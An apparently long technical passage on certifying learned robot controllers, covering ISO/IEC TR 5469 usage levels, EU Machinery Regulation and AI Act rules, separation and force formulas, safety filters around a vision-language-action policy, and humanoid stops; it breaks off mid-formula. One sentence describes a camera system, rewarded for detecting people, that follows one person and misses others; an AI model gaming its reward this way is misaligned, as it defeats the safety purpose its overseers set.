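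Suppose the safety controller slows the arm to 250 mm/s whenever the network reports a person nearby. If nothing else triggers the slowdown, the network is at Level A1 because, although ordinary code changes the speed, the arm keeps moving at full speed if the network misses a person. If a conventional laser scanner already triggers the required slowdown and the network only slows the arm a little earlier, the network is at Level C, because it provides extra risk reduction whose failure is not critical. If the network only compares its detections with the scanner's and reports discrepancies to a technician, Level A2 fits best.

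A network that decides when the arm stops is also at Level A1, unless an independent device can already provide all the required protection. The usage level does not distinguish a slowdown from an emergency, or a bruise from an amputation, so the engineer still needs the required performance level for that.

The network's parameters are the same in all of these cases, so a supplier cannot state the network's usage level without describing the rest of the cell. Giving one network all three jobs would also be a poor design. If it mistook a gloved hand for a roll of tape, it would direct the robot to reach for the hand and would not trigger a stop. Under TR 5469, a designer who uses one AI component to monitor another should justify the arrangement by how independent the two are.

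### Choosing between Class II and Class III

The wiring largely determines the usage level, but the technology class is often a matter of judgement. There is a good case for putting person detection in Class II, because people can label each camera image as showing a person or not and compare the network's output with the labels. The case is weaker for a VLA that decides when to stop, because the right moment depends on the instruction, the object in the gripper and where the arm will go next. Nobody can list all the instructions, and two experts may disagree about when the arm should stop in a given scene.

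The class also depends on the required risk reduction, because Class II requires methods that achieve "the necessary risk reduction". Suppose people approach the arm 20 times an hour and the detector misses one person in a million. It then fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is in the range for PL a. The comparison is rough, since those ranges are meant for hardware failures, but it suggests that the same detector, with the same evidence, might count as Class II for a function that needs PL a and as Class III for one that needs PL d.

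*The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the British Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), explains that traditional safety arguments rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and that this behaviour is safe across all its functions. Developers build AI with very different methods from those in the conventional standards, so they need alternative safety arguments. The guide found no generally agreed norms for good practice with AI, so two competent assessors could put the same detector in different classes.

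### Why trained networks resist specification

TR 5469 lists five problems with checking a learned component by the usual methods. The most basic is that nobody writes a specification for it in advance. A tester can trace each line of a conventional stop program to a sentence describing what the program should do. For a network, the training data and the loss function (the formula that scores the network's errors during training) replace those sentences. A requirement to recognise hands in gloves exists only as pictures of gloved hands, and nobody can point to the part of the network that fulfils it.

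The developers also cannot separate one behaviour from another. In a conventional system, engineers assign one or more measures to each risk and usually design the measures so that they don't interfere with each other. They can then test a light curtain, for example, separately from a speed limit. If a neural network that detects hands keeps missing dark gloves, its developers can add pictures of them to the training data, but training may also change how the network reacts to bare hands in poor light. The developers cannot be sure that the new pictures have had the intended effect, or that they have had no other effects.

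Test coverage is limited for a related reason. Software testers work from the description of the problem and the structure of the program, which roughly match in ordinary software. If the description has a rule for an interrupted light beam, the program has a branch for it that testers can run. A neural network has no branch for gloves, so testers can run every part of it without learning whether they have covered every kind of glove.

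A network can be unpredictable without being random. Many trained networks always compute the same output from the same image, but there are so many possible images that the outputs look random to an observer. Tiny changes in the input can also change the output greatly. TR 5469 cites research in which stickers on an object caused a network to give a completely different answer, and it warns that hardware faults or ordinary noise in the input can sometimes shift the output too.

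The last problem is drift, which has two forms. In data drift, the inputs change, for instance because someone installs a new camera or the winter light is lower than in the training pictures. In concept drift, the correct answer changes although the inputs may look the same. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that judges from a distance sensor whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If someone makes the machine faster, the old distance is no longer safe, but the sensor readings don't change.

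Drift is the least specific to AI of the five. A conventional laser scanner also protects people badly if someone speeds up the arm without enlarging the scanner's protective field. But an engineer can look up the arm speed used to set that field, while a network's assumptions are spread across its training data. The lack of a specification and the inseparable behaviours are more fundamental because they remain even if nothing in the factory changes.

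### Checking how the network was made

TR 5469 describes two ways to respond. Engineers can try to extract rules that a person can understand from the finished network, which in theory could bring it into Class I, but this is generally harder. They can also judge the risk indirectly by examining how the developers made the network. The three-stage realization principle structures this second approach by dividing an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and human expertise (the stage that includes training), and processing new inputs into outputs.

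At each stage, the developers define desirable properties, break them down into topics, choose methods for each topic and set criteria for accepting the results. They combine the criteria into one argument and compare it with a general standard of tolerable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. For the hand detector at the packing table, this could work as follows.

In the data stage, the developers start from the hazard analysis because, according to TR 5469, "what is not in the data cannot be learned." If the analysis includes a packer who reaches under the arm for a fallen roll of tape, the data must include that scene. The test pictures must also cover reasonable variations of it, such as sleeves, gloves, different skin tones and a half-hidden hand, and they must be numerous and diverse enough. The network must give stable answers for pictures that a person would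 group together.

In the training stage, the developers need evidence that the network has learned to recognise hands rather than something that often appears with them in the images. They keep the test data separate from the training data, possibly by having a different team or organisation do the testing. They also have to check what behaviour the training rewards. TR 5469 describes a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which might follow one person to keep detecting them and miss what happens elsewhere.

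In the output stage, the property could be a safe reaction to unfamiliar images. A separate monitor could compare each image with the training data and stop the arm if the image differs too much. Such monitors are difficult to build, because a network can give a wrong output with high confidence, and simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to reveal the gaps in its training data.

The principle turns a vague question about trust into a list of things an assessor can inspect. It replaces part of the missing specification, since the hazard analysis now determines what the data must contain. It helps less with inseparable behaviours, because developers must still repeat the tests for every hazard whenever they retrain the network. Each project must also choose its own properties and thresholds. Statistical tests can give a confidence interval for the error rate but no hard upper limit, and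 the interval holds only if the test pictures sufficiently resemble the workplace.

Suppliers' claims about such work need careful reading because machine learning and functional safety use terms differently. In machine learning, "validation" means checking during training whether the model has converged, while in functional safety it means confirming that the finished system provides the protection people need. A supplier who truthfully describes a network as validated may have checked only for convergence.

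### The successor, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In May 2024 they replaced the single document they had planned with three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for developers to meet, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. The vote and comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed in April 2026. National experts can still change a committee draft considerably, so developers cannot yet rely on its examples when designing a robot.

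According to BSI, a joint working group is writing the series, with members from the ISO/IEC committee for AI and the IEC committee for functional safety. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes a scope that closely resembles TR 5469's. It lists AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI used to develop and check safety functions. Engineers are to use Part 1 together with the applicable functional-safety standards. A hand detector would therefore still need a performance level or safety integrity level for its hardware and ordinary software, and Part 1 would add requirements for the trained model.

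### Self-evolving behaviour in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, bases its special rules for AI on whether a machine or component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", rather than on usage levels or technology classes. Two separate sets of obligations depend on this expression, but the regulation's list of definitions does not include it.

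One set concerns the control system of any machine that has such behaviour and operates with varying levels of autonomy, whether or not the AI has a safety function. The control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it inherently safe. Where software makes safety-related decisions, the machine must be able to record data about them, and the data must remain available for a year in case an authority asks for proof of conformity. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards that arise when the machine's behaviour evolves as intended.

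The movement space is easier to enforce than the task, which is much harder to delimit. An integrator can set limits on the arm's joints and position and have a conventional safety function monitor them. If the manufacturer defines the task as "clearing the table", an arm that picks up a knife is still within its task. A narrower definition, such as "moving closed cardboard boxes of up to 5 kg", would exclude the knife, but enforcing it requires a system that can recognise that the object is not a box. The legal requirement is therefore only as precise as the manufacturer's description of the task.

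Meeting the duty to allow correction at all times does not guarantee safety. TR 5469 warns that human supervision does not always reduce the risk enough and can even increase it. It gives the example of a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it is going slowly, without knowing that there is black ice on the road.

For all machines, the regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during any learning phase. This rule is more permissive than TR 5469, which allows no learning in use at Levels A to C. A learned detector could legally adapt to the light in a new building if the manufacturer can show that adapting never creates a hazard. With present methods, that would be very hard to show for a large network.

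### When an outside body has to assess the AI

The other set of obligations concerns AI that performs a safety function. The regulation lists six categories of product with a particularly serious risk, and two of them involve machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with self-evolving behaviour, such as a camera that detects people and commands a stop, and the other covers machines with such a system built in. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, confirms that an independent body must assess products in all six categories. For a machine with a built-in system, the assessment covers only that system, not the whole robot.

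A policy that only chooses grasps therefore does not need this assessment, even if it falls under the rule about task and movement space. Ordinary light curtains and safety controllers are on a second list with different procedures. The European Commission may move categories between the lists. Reasons for keeping a category on the stricter list include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, both of which currently apply to learned safety components.

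It is unresolved whether a network that stops learning before it is sold has self-evolving behaviour. Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets the regulation as applying to what a system can do, regardless of when it learned. On this reading, a network with fixed parameters may still count if its designers gave it the ability to adapt its behaviour based on what it learned. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading. The regulation's wording also gives some support to a narrow reading, because "evolution" and "learning phase" suggest a machine that changes after it leaves the factory.

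The broad reading nevertheless makes more sense of the law. TR 5469 accepts a network in a safety function only if it has finished learning. If such networks did not count as self-evolving, independent assessment would be mandatory almost only for components that the technical report already advises against, and not for the learned detectors that manufacturers are likely to sell. A fixed network also has the same opaque parameters and the same gaps in its training data as one that keeps learning. Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, a manufacturer who puts a learned detector in a stop function would be wise to plan for an independent assessment.

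### The AI Act after July 2026

The manufacturer of a robot arm with a learned person detector could have had to meet overlapping technical requirements under the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation to another section of the AI Act's annex (Council of the EU, 2026). As a result, only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to machinery, including the rule that determines which AI systems in products count as high-risk.

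The Commission has to add the requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts under powers from the legislators. These requirements include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for high-risk AI in other regulated products, so machinery does not get a longer grace period.

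From January 2027, manufacturers will thus have to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour for about a year and a half before these additional requirements apply. They may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until there are equivalent ones for machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation for occupational safety, says that manufacturers should in principle no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. It cautions that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain and how well the Commission adapts them to machines.

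The amendment also revised the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies, but AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance does not. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower and covers only separately sold components designed or intended for a safety function. A policy that chooses grasps is meant for automation, but its failure endangers someone if it swings a knife towards the packer. It could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation. It would probably still not count as high-risk, because that also requires the product to need an independent assessment, and a grasping policy behind a conventional stop does not trigger one.

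## Protective functions placed around a learned policy

The usual design keeps the learned policy out of the safety function. The policy outputs a proposed movement, and an independent function with a performance level limits the arm's speed, force or working space, or stops the arm when a person comes too close. At the packing table, the policy can send the gripper towards any object, but a separate safety controller cuts the power if the gripper crosses into the packer's half of the table. Engineers can give that stop a performance level without proving anything about the network's parameters.

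TR 5469 describes this arrangement as a supervision function that keeps the AI within a safe envelope, sometimes called a safety cage. It also warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI merely copies the limiter's behaviour, which removes the benefit of using machine learning.

A protective function can make the learned policy's own properties almost irrelevant to safety for some hazards but not for others, depending on how the function works and what it can detect.

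### Keeping people and the arm apart

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm early enough that nobody can touch it while it is still moving. In the simplest version, a light curtain marks a fixed boundary, and ISO 13855 gives its minimum distance from the hazard:

$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

$K$ is the speed at which a person approaches, $T$ is the time from when a beam is broken until the robot arm stops, and $C$ allows for how far a hand can pass through the curtain before a beam detects it. Ding and colleagues give $K$ as 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. They calculate $C$ as $8(d-14)$, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. According to Controls Drives Automation, the 2024 edition renames $C$ to $D_{DS}$ and adds a further supplement, $Z$.

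The Universal Robots UR5, a small fixed arm, can serve as an example. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a reaction time of 0.08 s and a stopping time of 0.15 s at medium speed, so $T$ is 0.23 s. With a curtain that detects objects of 30 mm, $C$ is 128 mm, and without a supplement

$$S = 2000 \times 0.23 + 128 = 588\ \text{mm}$$

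Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that a designer who calculates a distance of more than 500 mm may recalculate it with an approach speed of 1,600 mm/s, but may not use a distance below 500 mm. The second calculation gives 496 mm, so the curtain has to stand at least 500 mm from the arm's reach.

The policy can affect this result through $T$. An arm takes longer to stop when it is moving fast, carrying a heavy load and fully extended, and every extra tenth of a second adds at least 160 mm to the result. The designer therefore needs to use the longest stopping time that the hardware and the rated limits allow.

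A laser scanner can measure a person's distance continuously, so the arm can move faster when people are further away. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 makes the formulas for this case binding, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, write the required distance as

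$$R \geq v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + C$$

$v_h$ is the person's speed, $v$ the arm's speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $a$ the arm's deceleration. The first term is the distance the person covers before the arm stops. The next two are the distances the arm covers while the system reacts and while it brakes. With a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a margin $C$ of 0.25 m, the arm may move at up to 1.4 m/s when the person is 2 m away and up to about 0.56 m/s at 1 m, and it must stand still at 0.49 m.

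The distance depends on the person's assumed speed. The UR5 study assumed 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small, which gives a distance of about 0.35 m if the arm brakes at a constant rate. At 1.6 m/s, the distance would be 0.53 m.

### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting lets the moving arm touch a person but keeps the contact too weak to injure them. The standard distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the arm clamps a body part against something, from transient contact, in which the body part can recoil. It lists force and pressure limits for 29 body regions. Integrators now have to measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts.

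*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the force limit into a speed limit. If the body part behaves like a spring with stiffness $k$, it can absorb the energy $F_{max}^2/2k$ before the force exceeds $F_{max}$. Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives

$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}$$

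where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision.

A policy changes $m_r$ whenever it picks something up. If an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg grasps a 4 kg box, the permitted speed falls by 26 percent for a collision with a person's trunk (effective mass 40 kg), but by only 3 percent for a collision with a hand (0.6 kg), because the hand's small mass already limits the energy. The integrator has to set the speed for the heaviest object the gripper can hold, unless a rated function measures the load.

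Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, made a similar check for two arms with learned controllers on an electric-motor production line in South Korea. At the reduced speed used when people are nearby, 70 percent of normal, the faster arm had a peak kinetic energy of 0.295 J, which is below the 0.49 J limit for a hand but 2.7 times the 0.11 J limit for a face. Kim and colleagues considered contact with the face unlikely because the arms work 0.9 to 1.2 m above the floor. But a worker who bends down for a dropped cable would bring their face to that height, so the speed the study calculates for faces, 43 percent of normal, seems the better choice.

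### How the policy's errors become demands

Whenever the policy sends the gripper towards the packer's half of the table, the function that guards the boundary must stop the arm. The policy's error rate therefore partly determines the demand rate $D$.

Suppose the guarding function has a single channel that fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda$, and a technician tests it at intervals of $\tau$. A fault arises on average halfway between two tests, so the probability that the function is out of action when a demand comes is about $\lambda\tau/2$. This is the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If demands are rare compared with tests, the rate of hazardous events is

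$$\text{hazard rate} \approx D \times \text{PFD}$$

Halving the policy's errors then halves the hazard rate. If demands are frequent, almost every fault meets a demand before the next test, and the product no longer holds. Hazardous events can't occur more often than the function breaks down, so the hazard rate levels off at $\lambda$, which for this channel is the PFHD. This is why standards grade frequently demanded functions by PFHD. For demands that arrive at random, one expression covers both cases:

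$$\text{hazard rate} = \lambda\left[1 - \frac{1-e^{-D\tau}}{D\tau}\right]$$

A function with a PFHD of 5 × 10⁻⁷ that a technician tests once every 4,000 operating hours has a PFD of 0.001. In this example, a good policy crosses the boundary once every 40,000 hours and a bad one once every ten hours.

| | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per hour | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 |
| Demand rate × PFD | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ (not valid) |
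| Hazard rate per hour | 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Hazardous events a year, 1,000 robots at 4,000 hours each | 0.1 | 2 |

The bad policy makes 4,000 times as many errors but causes only about 20 times as many hazardous events. This supports the claim that a good envelope makes the policy's quality less important.

The calculation covers only random hardware failures, though. Suppose an engineer entered the gripper's length as 5 cm too short, so that one in a hundred forbidden movements gets past the boundary. This is a systematic failure, so $\lambda$ is no longer an upper limit on the hazard rate. The fleet would have one such event a year with the good policy and 4,000 with the bad one. The policy's quality matters most when the envelope has a design error, and nobody knows in advance whether it has one.

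### Filters that correct a movement

A protective stop interrupts the work. A safety filter instead changes the policy's command just enough to keep the arm within its limits. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is positive where the arm may be, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter accepts a command $u$ only if

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\alpha\,h(x)$$

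where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The arm may approach the boundary, but only at a speed that shrinks with the remaining distance. If $h$ is the distance to a post and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, the arm may approach at 1 m/s from half a metre away and at 0.2 m/s from 10 cm.

At each control step, a computer finds the permitted command closest to the policy's command:

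$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \geq -\alpha\,h(x)$$

If the policy commands 0.6 m/s towards the post, the filter does not change the command until the arm is 30 cm away, and then gradually slows the arm. If there is a way around the post, the filter can also add some sideways motion. An arm that starts within its limits stays within them as long as $h$ describes the surroundings correctly, a permitted command always exists, and the motors carry it out.

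*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) builds the separation rule into such a filter for a Universal Robots UR10e. Here $h$ is the smallest distance to the person that the filter predicts during emergency braking, minus a margin of 0.25 m. The prediction uses the person's measured speed and acceleration, whereas the conventional rule assumes the person keeps walking towards the robot. The filter runs 500 times a second. One version lets the robot leave its planned path freely to avoid the person. Another can slow the robot along the path and lets it deviate only within a narrow tube.

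In simulations of 15,000 seconds with recorded human movements, the arm performed programmed pick-and-place movements under each controller:

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional speed limit | 41 | 100% |
| Filter, free to deviate | 994 | 62.9% |
| Filter with tube | 789 | 92.9% |

The gain in productivity is large, but the conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" is too strong. In the test with a real arm and a live person, $h$ sometimes became negative while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had moved too fast for the arm to reverse in time. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin, which would lose some of the productivity gain. The filter also ran in Python on a desktop processor, so it has no performance level, and a rated stop is still necessary beneath it.

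### Filtering a vision-language-action model

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) applied a filter to π0.5, a successor of the VLA π0. The system uses lidar scanners and cameras to divide the space around the arm into occupied and free cells. It then sets $h$ to zero on every obstacle and computes $h$ in free space by solving Poisson's equation, which also describes the shape of a stretched membrane under pressure. The solution is positive in free space and smooth enough for the filter to use. A 3 cm grid covers the whole workspace, and a 1 cm grid covers the task area.

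The filter enforces the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm. When the gripper closes on an object, the system adds points on the object's surface, so a knife in the gripper would count as part of the robot. The policy supplies a new action chunk ten times a second. The filter corrects the arm's motion 150 times a second, so it can react to a person who moves in the middle of a chunk.

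The simulated benchmark SafeLIBERO places obstacles near the objects or along the arm's path. Each method completed 1,600 episodes:

| Method | No collision | Task completed | Completed without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| Earlier filter, gripper only | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without held objects | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

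The filter prevented most collisions without any retraining, and much of the benefit came from protecting the held object. It did not always improve task completion, which fell from 49.5 to 39 percent in the part of the benchmark that varies the target object. Some failures there occurred because the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors never detected, objects that slipped in the gripper and flaws in the simulator's contact model. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 76.9 to 8.8 percent, so about one in nine of the collision episodes remained. Even SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, requires a rarely demanded function to fail on fewer than one demand in ten. The comparison is rough because the benchmark deliberately puts obstacles in the way,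 but it shows that such a filter is better suited to reducing demands on a rated stop than to replacing the stop.

On a real Franka arm, the filter kept $h$ positive while the robot twice put a banana into a bowl, with a person and a ball repeatedly getting in its way. The system removes the banana and the bowl from its obstacle map so that the gripper can touch them. It would presumably also remove a knife if somebody asked for it. The filter prevents unwanted contact, but it can't judge whether an object is safe to pick up, which depends on what the object is and what the instruction means.

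### When a neural network detects the people

The case for an independent envelope is weakest when the protective function relies on learned perception. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a framework that uses deep learning to locate people and raises the robot arm's speed to the highest value their distance allows. The framework therefore permits full speed if the network misses someone.

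The cell at the Korean motor factory works in a similar way. A network uses lidar data to predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied. The arms stop if something enters the inner zone and slow to 70 percent if it enters only the outer one. The unfenced cell made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes, while workers approached every 12 to 15 minutes to load and unload. Those roughly two dozen approaches are far too few to show whether the detector misses one person in a thousand. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype rather than a certified safety system.

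Redundant hardware solves only part of this problem. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a person detector that uses two inexpensive RK3588 processors and is intended to meet Category 3 and PL d. Each processor analyses the camera images and produces its own safety signal. The processors exchange regular status messages and monitor each other's voltages, so if one fails, the other continues to protect people while the first restarts.

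Over 10,000 processing cycles in three scenes, the longest delay from image to safety signal was 58 milliseconds. In tests with deliberately caused faults, the system detected a stalled neural processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38 milliseconds. A sensor fault took 2 seconds to detect because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. A person walks 3.2 m in that time, during which protection depends entirely on the other channel having a working view.

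These tests show that the computers respond quickly and detect many of their own faults, but not how often the detector misses a person. Huang and colleagues report neither a miss rate nor a PFHD, and they do not claim full certification. If both processors run the same trained model, both may miss the same half-hidden worker, and the second copy then provides no extra protection. TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, such as different training data, development teams and sensors.

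The design also has a weakness in its distance rule, which the researchers derived with the help of a language model. The rule multiplies the relative speed of person and robot by the signal delay and adds 1.5 times the robot's braking distance, but it has no separate term for the distance the person walks while the robot brakes. For the UR5 above, moving at 0.3 m/s with a signal delay of 58 milliseconds, the rule gives about 14 cm. The standard formula gives 37 cm even before any margins, so the arm would stop too late even if both processors evaluated the rule correctly.

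Learned perception is less of a problem when it only advises an engineer. Bajrami and colleagues used a camera and a neural network to record where people stood over several shifts in two working factory cells, then proposed a different protective field for the existing laser scanner. A safety engineer reviews each proposal, and the field must still satisfy the separation formula. A detection error can make the proposal less productive, but the camera is not involved in stopping the arm.

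### Heat and falling loads

Distance and force limits also miss hazards that don't come from the robot's movement. ISO (2024) states that the separation distances in ISO 13855 do not protect against heat, ejected materials or falling objects. If a policy makes a robot pick up a hot pan, the pan can burn anyone who touches it even if the arm stays within every force limit. A protective stop can make the burn worse by holding the pan against the person.

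One of the arms at the Korean motor factory carries a soldering iron. The energy calculation assumes contact with a blunt object, so its result for hands does not cover burns from the tip.

A dropped load can exceed the contact limits even if the arm was moving slowly or not at all when it let go. A 5 kg box that falls one metre has an energy of about 49 J, a hundred times the 0.49 J limit for a hand in the same study. Whether a box falls on someone depends on how the policy grasps boxes and where it carries them, so the engineer needs either evidence about the policy or another safeguard, such as a gripper that holds its load without power combined with a rule that keeps loads away from people.

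### The temptation to loosen the limits

An envelope protects people only as long as nobody weakens it, and the production time lost to stops can tempt people to do so. Kim and colleagues recorded the production of ten motors and replayed the data with different stopping rules. Compared with no intervention, their neural monitor lengthened production by 9 percent, a zone calculated from the separation formula by 11 percent, and an immediate stop within a fixed margin around the table by 23 percent. The 11 percent figure is probably too low, because it is based on a stopping time of 0.01 s, a fifteenth of the UR5's.

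The size of the protective field involves a similar trade-off. A large field lets the arm move fast, but people just passing by keep stopping it. Shrinking the field reduces these stops but usually requires the arm to move more slowly. In one of the two cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, the scanner's safety distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 m and still meet the requirement. Productivity across both cells rose by 9 percent on average. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey in which 75 percent of German system integrators said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots.

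Companies nevertheless hesitated to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, because any change requires a new risk assessment. This caution protects people if it keeps the approved limits in place. It could also lead a shift supervisor under pressure to shrink the protective field quietly instead of asking for a review. ISO 10218-2 now makes this harder by requiring checksums and protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings. However, an authorised person can still enter a value that is too low, and has a reason to do so if the learned policy keeps stopping the line.

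## Robots that need their learned controller in order to stop

Most of the protective stops described so far end with a switch that cuts the power to an arm's motors. Electricity usually holds the joint brakes of an industrial arm open, so the brakes close by themselves when the power goes off. With its base bolted to the floor, the arm then stays in place without energy or computation. A walking humanoid would fall over if its motors lost power, and locking its joints would not reliably prevent this. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, warn that engineers must generally assume that a locked pose is unstable.

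IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. In a Category 0 stop, the control system cuts power to the motors immediately. In a Category 1 stop, it keeps the motors powered while they brake the machine, then cuts the power once the machine is at rest. A Category 2 stop brakes the machine in the same way but leaves the power on afterwards. These stop categories are unrelated to Categories B to 4 in ISO 13849-1.

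Existing standards allow only Categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and both end with the power off. A humanoid can meet that requirement safely only if it first reaches a posture it can hold without power, for example by sitting down. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the stop of their Unitree G1 to Category 1, but they leave the classification open until someone verifies whether and when the robot's power goes off. Category 2 seems a better fit, because the G1 needs power to stay upright after it has stopped.

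### Where certification ends in the Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues built as much of their humanoid's stop function as they could from certified parts, to identify the part that nobody can yet certify. The safety controller sends its stop command over industrial Wi-Fi with PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers each message, adds a checksum and sets a time limit. If no valid message arrives within 192 milliseconds, the robot must stop on its own.

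A software controller on the G1's onboard Linux computer receives the stop command and passes it to the balancing policy, which brings the robot to a standstill. The computer is ordinary commercial hardware, so the receiving software has no performance level. The balancing policy is proprietary, and nobody has established its failure rate, diagnostic coverage or response to a faulty sensor. The G1 has no certifiable equivalent of the two contactors in the Siemens reference chain, so its stop chain as a whole has no PFHD.

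Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap", because machine-safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe. The G1 also stops for obstacles that its onboard lidar detects, but Ding and colleagues leave this function out of the safety argument because nobody has shown its performance level or its independence from the rest of the robot.

### A second to stop, two metres of distance

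The time from a broken beam to a standstill has six parts:

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms | Data sheet |
| Safety input | 4–10 ms | Configuration |
| Safety controller | 15–40 ms | Measurement |
| Radio transmission | 30–39 ms (limit 192 ms) | Measurement and configuration |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms | Measurement |
| Mechanical stop | 0.3–1.0 s | Measurement on video |

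The longest times add up to 1.12 s, which Ding and colleagues round to 1.1 s. The light curtain, the safety controller and the radio link account for only 0.10 s of this. The remaining 1.02 s depends on the robot, so faster certified components would hardly shorten the stop.

The total is also somewhat optimistic because it uses the measured radio delay, and a message could take longer, such as 150 milliseconds, without triggering the time limit. With the full 192 milliseconds, the total is 1.27 s, which a designer should use to place the light curtain.

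At the ISO 13855 walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, even a stopping time of 1.1 s requires a minimum distance of 1.76 m between the light curtain and the robot, before any additions. This is more than the 1.5 m side of the cell. A stopping time of 1.27 s raises the distance to 2.04 m, and a curtain that detects objects of 30 mm adds 0.13 m. If the robot walked towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s and slowed down only at the end, it would cover another 0.64 m, for a total of 2.8 m. The UR5 arm needed 0.5 m with the same kind of curtain.

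Ding and colleagues limit the robot's speed and the points it may walk to, which reduces the last term. They give the formula for the distance but not its value for their cell. A curtain along the cell's long side has to stand outside the cell, which takes up floor space that a fixed arm would not need.

### Twelve trials without a fall

The researchers planned eight kinds of trial, including some in which people break the light curtain while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down, but they report reliability results only for loss of communication. They switched off the Wi-Fi access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged its network cable and stopped the safety controller, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s in all twelve trials.

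This is encouraging, because an earlier design of another humanoid, Agility Robotics' Digit, fell over when it lost contact with its safety controller. But twelve trials without a fall only rule out fall rates above 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The four methods also add less variety than they seem to, since in each case the robot stops receiving valid messages. The trials do not show what happens on a slippery floor, after a push or with a heavy load. The longest trial also took slightly more than 1.2 s, the sum of the time limit and the slowest measured stop, so the mechanical stop may sometimes take longer than one second.

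### Stopping in the middle of a step

The time and the outcome of a stop depend on where the robot is in its step. With both feet on the floor, it has a large area of support and can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step before it can stand still. A simple model that treats the robot as an inverted pendulum shows where the foot has to go:

$$x_{\text{capture}} = x + v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

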